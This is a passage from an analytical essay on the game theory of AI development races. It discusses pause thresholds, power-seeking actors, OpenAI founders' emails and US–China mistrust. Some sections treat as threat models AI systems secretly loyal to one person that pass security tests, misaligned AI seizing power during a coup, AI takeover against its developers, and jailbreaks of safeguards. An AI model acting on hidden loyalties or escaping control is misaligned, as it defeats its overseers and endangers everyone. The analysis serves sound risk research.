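Real developers have more than two choices, because they can vary how much care they take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the enmity between teams if another team wins safely. Enmity runs from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

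Teams draw their capabilities at random from a range between 0 and some maximum. If the maximum is high, skill mostly decides the race. If it is low, a team can get ahead by skimping on safety. When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by the maximum capability. The extra chance of winning is worth the safety level times the enmity. Against this, the cut raises the chance of disaster if the team wins, which with n equal teams happens one time in n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

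safety level = maximum capability / (enmity × number of teams),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues derive other formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
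|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except in some cases where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. At a maximum capability of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, a race between five teams carries a 4.0% risk, compared with 4.7% for two teams. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

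The effect of sharing information about capabilities is harder to judge. The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. But making all capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. This isn't a strong argument against inspections, since the teams in the model cannot make agreements. Whether a rival has stopped is also different information from who is ahead, though in practice inspectors might find it difficult to report one without revealing the other.

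These risks are high partly because Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team at maximum enmity considers a disaster no worse than a rival's victory. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, C is then 0, which is below every limit in their table. A team that thought a disaster much worse than defeat would take more care.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) treats speed as a matter of degree, with companies choosing how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In his main example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the single rule that best served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 4.1%. Gan counts only the companies' own potential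 losses, so a rule that also counted everyone else's would probably be stricter.

Gan finds that the difference arises because each company wants the commercial prize for coming first and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Removing the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 69% of it if that risk is 25%. The prize's share depends on which cause is removed first, and averaged over both orders it is 65% and 44%, respectively. Adding more companies makes each of them race harder, and if one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way.

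The prize matters so much partly because of how Gan sets up the model. He takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and makes the contest just intense enough for companies to put half their computing power into capability research. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no level of intensity produces that result. His numbers are therefore a better guide to how a race works than to how fast companies would go without one.

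According to Gan, a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh has much the same threshold as the simpler games, in that two firms race for ever if the risk is low but cannot if it is high. In their model, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model, ignorance of capabilities makes teams safer. These results are compatible because secrecy can lead rivals with no agreement to act more safely, but can also undermine an agreement by making cheating hard to detect.

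### How much better off is the winner?

The winner's advantage, A, compares winning with coming second, while W compares winning with a joint pause, so in the simplest game A is W + L. If a pause means that nobody builds superintelligence, A affects only how strongly a racing rival draws others into the race. If the pause still ends with a winner, as in the models of Roussel and colleagues and of Abraham and colleagues, A helps set the threshold itself. Cutting A from 1 to 0.7 roughly halves the lower limit for equal rivals.

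Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay on the future of AI was reportedly influential in US policy circles, thinks A is enormous. He wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival is at stake. The argument is that AI could do most or all human work, which would speed up research and economic growth, and that the resulting economic and technological lead would then become a military one.

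Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first to build AGI could dominate everyone else. Very advanced AI might well overpower a country with today's AI but not a country with AI one step behind, so the winner would need a lead of many steps to dominate. They cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggesting that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Military strength depends largely on having many weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics may limit how fast AI can help make them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worked on *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and Dung worked on Roussel and colleagues' paper, so these three papers are not independent.

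A long lead would also be hard to keep. Improving the best model takes more and more computing power and data, while a follower can train its own model on the answers the leader's model gives. It might also steal the leader's model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level can keep out a determined and well-equipped state. A state that expected to be dominated could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

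Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 and a joint decision not to race is worth 3. They think domination is less likely than supporters of a race believe, so they lower the value of racing alone to 3, and racing is no longer always the better choice. But 3 is exactly the threshold, so a slightly higher value would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again, while a slightly lower one would make it a stag hunt. They warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers, and their arguments don't establish whether the actual value is above or below the threshold.

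Experts on nuclear weapons also disagree about whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, which protects a weaker nuclear power from a stronger one. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat these methods, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. He also expects procurement and production to delay the use of new ideas. Rendall and colleagues think predictions about superintelligence are very uncertain either way, and they cite no test that could settle the disagreement.

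The short leads among today's companies support the doubters, but they may be a poor guide to what happens if AI begins to speed up its own development. In Gan's main example, development takes 18 months but accelerates so much that the second half of the progress takes only about three. A rival following the same path six months behind would be less than a third of the way along when the leader finished. So a lead that matters little now could become a very large gap in progress, even if it stayed the same length in time.

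Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer, much as Katzke and Futerman do, that such rapid progress would also make a loss of control more likely. In the formula, it raises both W and q. If W rose from 10 to 30 while D stayed at 90, the threshold would rise from 10% to 25%. A country that expected a 15% risk would have paused before, but would now race unless the faster progress had also pushed the risk above 25%.

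## Power-seeking actors and what they gain from racing

The value of winning, W, can include money, security, medical advances, fame and, for some people, power over everybody else. A power-seeking actor is a person, company or state that values control over others enough to accept a higher risk of AI takeover to get it.

We can apply this definition by asking how much risk an actor would accept if winning brought everything except control. Suppose a founder would race against paused rivals at a takeover risk of up to 30%, but only up to 10% if victory made him just as rich, safe and famous without giving him power over other people. He is a power-seeking actor, and the 20-point difference measures how much the power matters to him. If both limits were 30%, he would be a gambler but not a power-seeking actor.

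An actor can be power-seeking whether or not his intentions are good. Someone who wants to rule the world to end poverty is a power-seeking actor if he accepts a higher risk of AI takeover to do it, and so is someone who accepts that risk because he enjoys giving orders. Most founders want control of their companies, but a founder counts as power-seeking only if his company's AI would give him power over people outside the company and he would accept a higher risk of AI takeover to get that power.

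### Other motives for racing

Companies and governments can race hard without wanting power over anyone. From outside, they may look the same as actors who seek power, but different things would make each group stop.

A company that races for profit wants the income that goes to whoever has the best model, and would stop if a pause paid as well as racing. Gan finds that removing the commercial prize closes most of the gap between a race and the safest common pace. This applies to such companies, but would not apply to an actor that wanted control, because it could still gain control by racing.

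Before OpenAI existed, its founders put in writing that they were motivated by fear of a rival. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message that Altman sent in May 2015 to Elon Musk, who went on to found OpenAI with him and now runs a competing AI company. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not", so it seemed good to him for someone other than Google to do it first. Taken at face value, this motive would disappear if Google and everyone else stopped.

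Fear of rivals can also be self-reinforcing. In a February 2016 email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Musk told his colleagues that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. This is sensible advice for most businesses, but if every company in a stag hunt overestimates how fast its rivals are moving, they may all race when they would have preferred to pause.

Other actors race because they think the risk is small. In January 2018 Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, wrote that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Someone with ordinary values can race if he believes that, and evidence that the problem is harder should change his mind. More than eight years later, OpenAI's chief scientist signed the statement asking for tools to slow AI development. An actor that wants control would need evidence of a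 much greater risk before it stopped.

A leader may also race because the people who gave him power can take it back. In November 2023, neither Altman nor OpenAI's board could be sure of staying in charge. The board dismissed him, and Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) describes texts in which he pleaded to attend board meetings and was refused. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he soon returned and that two of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

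Ortutay and O'Brien add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company were all preparing to sell shares to the public, which would give each of them many more owners to satisfy. A chief executive may race just to keep those owners' support, without wanting to rule anyone. A law that stopped every company at once would hinder a power-seeking actor, but it would help this chief executive, because investors could no longer replace him with someone faster or move their money to a faster rival.

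### An example with shares of control

As an illustration, suppose that control over the world's future can be divided into shares. An actor holds a share x as long as everyone pauses, and values it at x<sup>a</sup>. If the actor wins the race and its AI obeys, it gets all the control, which it values at 1. It values both losing the race and an AI takeover at 0.

The lower the exponent a, the faster the actor's gains from additional power diminish. If a = 1, full control is ten times as good for the actor as a tenth of it. If a = 0.5, it is about three times as good, and if a = 0.1, it is only about 26% better.

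An actor that races while the rest of the world pauses gets 1 − q on average, where q is the takeover risk. By pausing it would get x<sup>a</sup>. So it prefers to race if

q < 1 − x<sup>a</sup>.

This is the threshold risk q* with W = 1 − x<sup>a</sup> and D = x<sup>a</sup>. If its rivals race too and it has an even chance of winning, it gets (1 − q)/2. It then prefers a joint race to a joint pause if

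q < 1 − 2x<sup>a</sup>.

For an actor that already holds a tenth of the control (x = 0.1), the limits are:

| Exponent (a) | Races against a paused world if the risk is below | Prefers a joint race to a joint pause if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 21% | never |

In the middle row, at a takeover risk of 50%, a joint pause is worth 0.32 to this actor, cheating on the pause is worth 0.50, and a joint race is worth 0.25. The actor will cheat if it can do so in secret. If inspectors would expose it at once and its rivals would start racing again, cheating would bring only 0.25, so it would do better to keep the agreement.

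If the risk falls to 20%, a joint pause is still worth 0.32 to this actor, but a joint race is worth 0.40. Inspectors can still catch it cheating, but that no longer deters it, because it would rather race openly than pause. Verification can remove the temptation to cheat on a pause, but it can't persuade an actor to pause when that actor prefers a joint race.

An actor in deadlock might still sign an agreement if it expected the inspections to fail. At a 20% risk, racing secretly against a paused world is worth 0.80, twice as much as an open race. So signing a treaty with weak inspections is weak evidence that an actor wants a pause. Accepting strict inspections is better evidence, although a cautious actor might also refuse them for fear that inspectors would steal its research.

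An actor's starting share of control also matters, because an actor with less control has less to lose by racing. If a = 0.5 and everyone else has paused, an actor with half of all control races only if the risk is below 29%, while one with a hundredth races at any risk below 90%. A company or state in second place may therefore be harder to bring into a pause than the leader, even if it wants power no more than the leader does.

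### How AI could replace accomplices

Wanting power gives an actor a reason to race only if AI would help them get it. Seizing a country today requires many accomplices. Soldiers have to threaten fellow citizens and officials have to carry out unlawful orders, and the attempt may fail if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could do this work instead, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to take power.

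They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to him, pass their security tests and later carry out a coup from inside the armed forces. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power until nobody could stop them.

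OpenAI's 2023 crisis suggests what would be lost if a company no longer needed its staff. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, helped remove Altman, then signed a letter calling for his return. Sutskever testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Most of the staff had signed the letter and were threatening to leave, and without them there would have been little left to run. Employees can't threaten a company in this way if AI can do their work.

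Sutskever and Brockman had foreseen something similar in 2017. Musk told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, writing that once the company was really on track to build AGI, the company would matter far more than any individual.

A coup at home does not require winning a race against other countries. AI that can replace soldiers would be useful to a would-be dictator even if a foreign rival had something better. He might therefore oppose a pause that came before AI could do this, but be content with a later one that let him keep the AI he needed. He would need to be ahead of other countries only if he also wanted power over them.

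### Malevolent leaders

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) look at the people most likely to misuse such power. They define malevolent people as those who score very high on at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others without regard to morality), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Their definitions of both Machiavellianism and narcissism include an obsession with power. Hitler, Stalin and Mao are their main historical examples, and they think people with such traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders.

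Malevolent leaders could be dangerous in a race because they may value control very highly and may also be careless. Althaus and Baumann cite studies that link psychopathy in particular with extreme risk-taking, and infer that malevolent people who run an AI project are more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions. Such leaders might accept a 40% risk of AI takeover, or persuade themselves that it was only 5%.

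Advanced AI could also give a dictator more than any earlier dictator had. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with AI that obeyed him and with mind uploading, a hypothetical technology for running a person's mind on a computer. Such a dictator would not have to die, so his rule might never end. In the example with shares of control, a dictator who cared little for anything short of total and permanent rule would have an exponent above 1. If this exponent, a, is 2, an actor with a tenth of the control would race against a paused world at any risk below 99%.

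Althaus and Baumann admit that the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers such as wars and arms races is fairly weak. The personalities of dead rulers are hard to judge, and historians may look harder for cruelty in those who did great harm. Most research on psychopaths also uses prisoners, which leaves out people who were never caught. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people have good self-control and can pass for selfless visionaries.

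This last point weakens their argument about carelessness. If the people to worry about are patient and strategic, we can learn little about how they would run an AI project from studies of impulsive criminals. A patient tyrant might test his AI very carefully, because his own rule would depend on it. He could still be willing to take a large risk, but he would probably know he was taking it.

### What founders and governments have put in writing

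By 2017 OpenAI's founders were worried that one of them might gain too much power. OpenAI was still a non-profit, and they were negotiating how to set up a company that could raise billions of dollars for computing power. OpenAI says Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. It published the founders' emails during a lawsuit that Musk had brought against it, so the selection presumably favours its side. In an email of 13 September, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He expected to have 25% influence once the board had grown to sixteen members.

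A week later Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the plan could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they thought the negotiation had shown that absolute control was extremely important to him. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and for the same reason they objected to a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and told them either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a non-profit.

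When Musk's lawsuit came to trial in 2026, Altman testified that the founders had once asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died. According to Altman, Musk said he hadn't thought about it much, and might pass the company on to his children. Altman called this a "hair-raising moment" (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Sam Altman takes the stand in trial that could determine OpenAI's future*).

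But Musk testified that his majority would have shrunk as OpenAI took on more shareholders, just as his stake in Tesla had shrunk to about 15% (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*). OpenAI replied that he had given no assurance that he would ever give up his majority on the board. The court did not settle the matter, because the judge dismissed Musk's claims for being filed too late (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*).

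These documents show that Musk asked for control of a company and that his colleagues feared where that control might lead. They don't show what he would have done with AGI, or what takeover risk he would have accepted to get it, so they can't establish that he was a power-seeking actor in the sense used here. Sutskever and Brockman had doubts about Altman too, and in the same email they asked him why the CEO title mattered so much to him and how AGI was connected with his political goals.

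They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had been driving their decisions, and that they had not pushed harder on control because their own shares seemed good enough. People who only want money can help someone else gain power by not objecting while the deal is good for them.

In an email of January 2018, Brockman argued against racing regardless of the danger. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", he wrote, and he wanted OpenAI to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan for preferring communist rule to nuclear war. He also proposed a massive data centre, custom chips and growth from about 40 employees to 900 within four years. These positions are consistent because someone can think that losing is better than an AI takeover and still risk a takeover to win.

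Governments state their ambitions more openly. An executive order President Trump signed in January 2025 made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In 2017, China announced plans to match the United States in AI by 2020 and lead the world by 2030. According to OpenAI's summary, a news article about China's plan that Musk forwarded to his colleagues listed farming, manufacturing, homeland security and surveillance among the plan's purposes. In its own post, OpenAI calls it critical for the United States to remain the global leader.

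Dominance in this sense may mean selling the best products and having the best-equipped army, which is much less than ruling other countries. The executive order's stated aims are human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Surveillance gives a government power mostly over its own citizens, and it doesn't require superintelligence. A government that wanted AI mainly for surveillance could keep using its existing systems during a pause.

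A pause would fit the United States' stated aims better than China's. The United States is ahead and would keep its lead if the pause froze everyone in place. China would have to give up its goal of leading by 2030 unless it could catch up during the pause by other means. Neither government has said how much takeover risk it would accept to be first, so these documents don't show whether either is in deadlock.

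### What a would-be ruler has to lose

Even an actor that badly wants power has reasons to be careful. It would lose everything in an AI takeover, it needs its AI to obey it, it may not gain much from more power, and it may already have a lot to protect. Some of these are reasons to pause, while others are only reasons to do alignment research.

The example with shares of control understates how much people would lose in a takeover. It includes only the loss of control, and most people have very little control to lose. If everyone on Earth had an equal share, an ordinary person with a = 0.1 would accept a takeover risk of almost 90% for the chance to rule the world. Hardly anyone would do so, because people also want to stay alive.

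Suppose, then, that half of what absolute rule would be worth to an actor comes just from being alive in a world that humans still run. It keeps this half if everyone pauses, and also if a human rival wins and spares it. Only a takeover destroys it. For a starting share of a tenth, the limits become:

| Exponent (a) | Races against a paused world if the risk is below | Prefers a joint race to a joint pause if the risk is below |
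|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 10% | never |

The wish to survive halves the highest takeover risk at which each actor would race against a paused world, and it shrinks the range of risks in which the actor is in deadlock by even more. But at a takeover risk of 10%, the actors in the first two rows would still prefer a joint race to a joint pause. The first row's limit for racing against a paused world would fall to 9% only if survival made up 90% of the value of absolute rule. The wish to survive can lead a would-be ruler to pause, but only if he thinks the takeover risk is high or cares much more about his life than about power.

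A ruler who expected a victorious rival to kill him would have more reason to want a joint pause. With an even chance of winning, he would value a joint race at 0.5 at most and a joint pause at 0.55 or more in all three rows, so he would not be in deadlock at any level of risk. He might still cheat, and he would certainly race if he thought his rival was racing, but inspections could help in his case.

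A would-be ruler needs AI that is aligned with him, so he has a strong interest in alignment research. He may need alignment even more than a company selling a product does. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone attempting such a coup has to trust the AI to seize power for him and cannot easily use humans to control it at the same time. An attempt could therefore make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. When the plotter removes people who might refuse his orders, he also loses the people who might notice that the AI had stopped following those orders.

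This is a good reason for him to pay for research on making AI follow orders and on detecting hidden goals, which would help everyone if he published it. But he would not want every kind of safeguard. An AI that refused to help anyone overthrow a government would be useless to him. He is also likely to prefer private research to public audits, because he would want to know whether one of his engineers had made the AI secretly loyal to someone else without letting outside inspectors discover a secret loyalty to himself.

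As in Grace's game, though, success in this research can make a pause harder to keep. At a takeover risk of 40%, an actor in the middle row of the second table would keep a pause if it trusted its rivals to do the same. If alignment research cut the risk to 30%, the actor would be tempted to cheat, and at 10% it would rather race openly. An actor that needs a few more months to make its AI obedient may well support a delay of that length, but it has no reason to support a longer one.

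How much a ruler would gain from more power depends on what he wants it for. Someone who wants comfort, admiration and safety can have nearly all of it with a small share of the world's control. He resembles the actor with a = 0.1, who never prefers a joint race to a joint pause. Someone who wants the whole world to live by his religion or ideology may care about every additional country as much as the last, which makes a = 1 more realistic. People who reach the top of a government or a large company have usually kept seeking power long after they had enough to live well. Those who do tire of seeking power have a reason to pause that doesn't depend on any progress in alignment.

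The same is true of having a lot to lose. With a = 1 in the second table, an actor with a tenth of all control would race while everyone else paused if the risk were no higher than 45%. An actor with half of all control would do so only up to a 25% risk, and would never prefer a joint race to a joint pause. The heads of the strongest states and companies should therefore be easier to persuade to pause than ambitious people with less power.

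But this holds only if they expect to keep their power during the pause. A president in his last term, or a chief executive whose investors are losing patience, may have a large share of power today and almost none in three years. If he cares about power for himself, he will compare the gamble of racing with the share he expects to have later, so he may accept nearly as much risk as someone who has little power now.

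## Why cautious actors race when they fear a power-seeking rival

An AI race can continue even if none of the governments in it seeks power. Cautious governments that suspect one another of wanting control may all race for fear of losing, and each will then take the others' racing as a sign that its suspicions were right.

The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A country that fears invasion builds tanks, and its neighbour, seeing that they could be used to invade, builds tanks too. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. When defence is easier, a state can protect itself without threatening others much. A peaceful state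 can also show its intentions by building only fortifications, if the two kinds of weapons look different.

It is hard to tell defensive AI from offensive AI because the same data centre can be used to design medicines or cyberattacks. Whether attack is easier than defence depends on how large an advantage the winner gains. Attack would be much easier if the first superintelligence could subdue every other country. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that a country slightly behind could still defend itself, the dilemma is milder.

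Reactions to Amodei's plan to slow AI development followed Jervis's pattern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei asked AI companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the speed of progress, and asked their governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he also urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment for making them. To an American, these restrictions protect the lead that makes it possible to slow down without being overtaken. The state newspaper China Daily saw the proposal as a plan "to blunt China's AI advance", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

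A state newspaper has its own reasons to write this, but even a Chinese official who fully believed Amodei's concern about safety could object that the plan would leave China further behind. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese regulators also warn that AI may go beyond human control, so the two sides can agree about that danger and still feel threatened by each other's precautions.

### How confident an actor must be before it pauses

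How much suspicion a pause can survive depends on four payoffs. Let R be an actor's payoff if both sides pause, T its payoff if it races alone, S its payoff if it pauses alone, and P its payoff if both race. If p is the chance that the rival pauses, then pausing pays pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing pays pT + (1 − p)P. Pausing is at least as good if

p ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

Here P − S is what the actor loses by pausing when its rival races, and R − T is what it loses by racing when its rival would have paused. The formula applies to a stag hunt, where both differences are positive. Jervis, who also used the stag hunt, made much the same point in words. Cooperation becomes more likely if actors gain more from mutual restraint, lose less from being exploited, or gain less from cheating.

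Take an actor for whom winning is worth W = 1 and an AI takeover −9 (D = 9), compared with a joint pause. Its threshold risk is 10%. If the actual takeover risk is 20%, racing against a paused rival is worth −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets from a joint pause. How confident it must be then depends on L, the loss it would suffer if its rival won:

| Loss if the rival wins (L) | Pausing alone (S) | Both racing (P) | Confidence needed |
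|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.6 | −1.8 | 44% |
| 5 | −5.8 | −3.4 | 71% |
| 9 | −9.0 | −5.0 | 80% |

The game stays a stag hunt however large L is, since a paused rival can't win. But if L is large, a small suspicion can prevent a pause. Suppose that two cautious governments each have L = 5, so each needs to be 71% sure that the other will pause before it will pause itself. Each is 75% sure that the other is cautious too, and is certain that a power-seeking rival would race. If each were also certain that a cautious rival would pause, 75% would be enough. But a cautious rival will pause only if it trusts the other side enough. If each government thinks there is a 90% chance that a cautious rival trusts it enough, it puts the chance that its rival will pause at 0.75 × 0.9, or 67.5%. So both race, although neither seeks power and each thinks the other probably doesn't either.

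More actors make this worse. If one holdout is enough to spoil a pause and each rival is independently 95% likely to keep it, the chance that all of them keep it is 74% with six rivals and 70% with seven. With L = 5, adding the seventh rival would make racing the better choice.

The table assumes that joining a race doesn't change the takeover risk. If the risk is higher when both sides race, the size of L matters even more. For example, if the risk is 15% when one side races and 25% when both do, an actor with L = 1 should pause whatever its rival does, because joining the race would add more danger than its chance of winning is worth. An actor with L = 5 would still join a race, and would pause only if it were at least 79% sure that its rival would pause too.

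### Signs that a rival is cautious

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) examines how states form such beliefs. In his models, some states want only security and would return cooperation, while others would exploit it, and a state doesn't know which kind it faces. Kydd defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. States can build trust through costly signals, which are gestures whose drawbacks a trustworthy state would accept but an untrustworthy one would not.

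Suppose a government is 60% sure that its rival is cautious, and the rival's leader then gives a speech in favour of a pause. If 95% of cautious leaders and 90% of power-seeking ones would give that speech, the government should now be only 61% sure. Suppose the leader instead opened his largest data centres to foreign inspectors. If perhaps 80% of cautious leaders but only 20% of power-seeking ones would do that, the government should be 86% sure.

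Kydd's main example of successful reassurance is the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan, accepted a treaty that removed a whole class of missiles, and announced that he would cut his armed forces by half a million men without asking for anything in return. A Soviet leader who planned to attack Western Europe would have been very unlikely to do all this.

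Gorbachev could give up half a million soldiers because nuclear weapons still protected his country. A government that thinks a six-month delay could end its independence can't make as large a concession on AI. It might have to begin with smaller concessions, which would prove less about its trustworthiness. Kydd also concluded that much of the West's mistrust during the Cold War was justified because the Soviet Union wasn't trustworthy. A cautious actor that races to develop AI may also have judged its rival correctly.

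### How bad a rival's victory would be

The case for a high L usually starts with the Chinese government. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that democracies must lead in AI because authoritarian rule has so far depended on human enforcers, and AI could do their work on a much larger scale. Its military argument is that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure.

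Anthropic's paper also describes Chinese companies as less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results by 2025. When US government testers used a common trick for getting around a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures mostly concern misuse. They are relevant to takeover risk only if companies that are careless about misuse are also careless about keeping control of their AI, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the tests.

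Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives promoted the idea of an AI race with China, which serves their interests. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, attended President Trump's inauguration in 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war. Wang may have been right, but his claim is weak evidence because he had an interest in making it.

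In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would give a country military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. Like Katzke and Futerman, he doubts that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant.

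A government can also be brutal at home without wanting to rule anyone else. Most victims of Chinese repression are Chinese, and a state's treatment of its own citizens is an unreliable guide to its foreign ambitions. Anthropic replies in its paper that China exports surveillance technology to other autocrats and hacks foreign companies and governments. Both harm people abroad, though much less than living under Chinese rule would.

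Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes a different objection, that a catastrophic loss of control would hurt countries inside and outside a democratic coalition alike. This is a reason to include China in an agreement, but it doesn't reduce L, because someone can believe that a takeover would hurt everyone equally and still dread a Chinese victory.

The Substack essay *America First* considers whether the United States could slow down alone, since an agreement is needed only if China might otherwise overtake it. If China couldn't, the United States would lose little by pausing alone, even with a high L. Most estimates put China six to nine months behind, which might justify a short American slowdown but not a long one.

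In the worst case, a rival uses obedient AI to rule the world. Some people argue that this could be worse than an AI takeover. Anyone who seized the world would probably be unusually ruthless, and might want revenge or enjoy cruelty. AI companies train their models to be honest and considerate, so an AI that took over might keep some of those values, and it would have no obvious reason to be sadistic.

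But an AI that takes over has defied its developers, which suggests that at least part of its training failed. Future models may also learn much more from automated tasks that reward results than from training to be kind, and their goals might include nothing that people value. A human ruler would probably want some other people around, if only to obey and admire him, and as long as humanity survives, its situation can improve. This argument is weaker if AI could keep the ruler alive indefinitely and replace his subjects, but an AI takeover still seems worse on average than a human one, though the cruellest human rulers could be an exception.

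Even someone who thinks human tyranny would be twice as bad as an AI takeover should consider that a rival's victory might not lead to tyranny. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it would, for a loss of 18, and that losing the race otherwise means a loss of 1. Then L averages 4.4, and a pause requires 68% confidence. If tyranny were certain to follow, a pause would require 88% confidence.

A citizen may have the same fear about his own leaders. Suppose he thinks they would set up an equally bad tyranny 10% of the time if they won. His own side's victory is then worth −0.9 to him on average instead of 1, and he would favour a pause if he were just 36% sure that the rival would keep it. A leader who expected to be the tyrant would not share this reason for caution.

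### When rivals can watch each other

The analysis so far assumes that each side decides only once. In practice, a company can slow down, see what its rival does and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that can do this, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its progress so far. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays within the limit that safety research has reached. Beyond that limit, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk either stays constant or grows as the leading firm gets further beyond the limit. Pausing beyond the limit doesn't remove the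 risk immediately, because existing models stay dangerous until safety research catches up.

A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Suppose they are level with each other and exactly at the safe limit, and that going beyond it carries a constant rate of risk, λ. They can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing at speed g along the limit. Pacing together costs each firm (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth and avoids λ. So both do better by pacing if

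λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, because it also loses ground. For a leader facing such a rival, slowing down for a while pays only if

λ > (1 − g)α.

If the risk grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an equivalent constant rate. The two limits divide the possible levels of risk into three regions. The table uses sample values from their paper (α = 2, β = 1), with a year as the unit of time, and gives the chance of disaster in a year spent beyond the safe limit:

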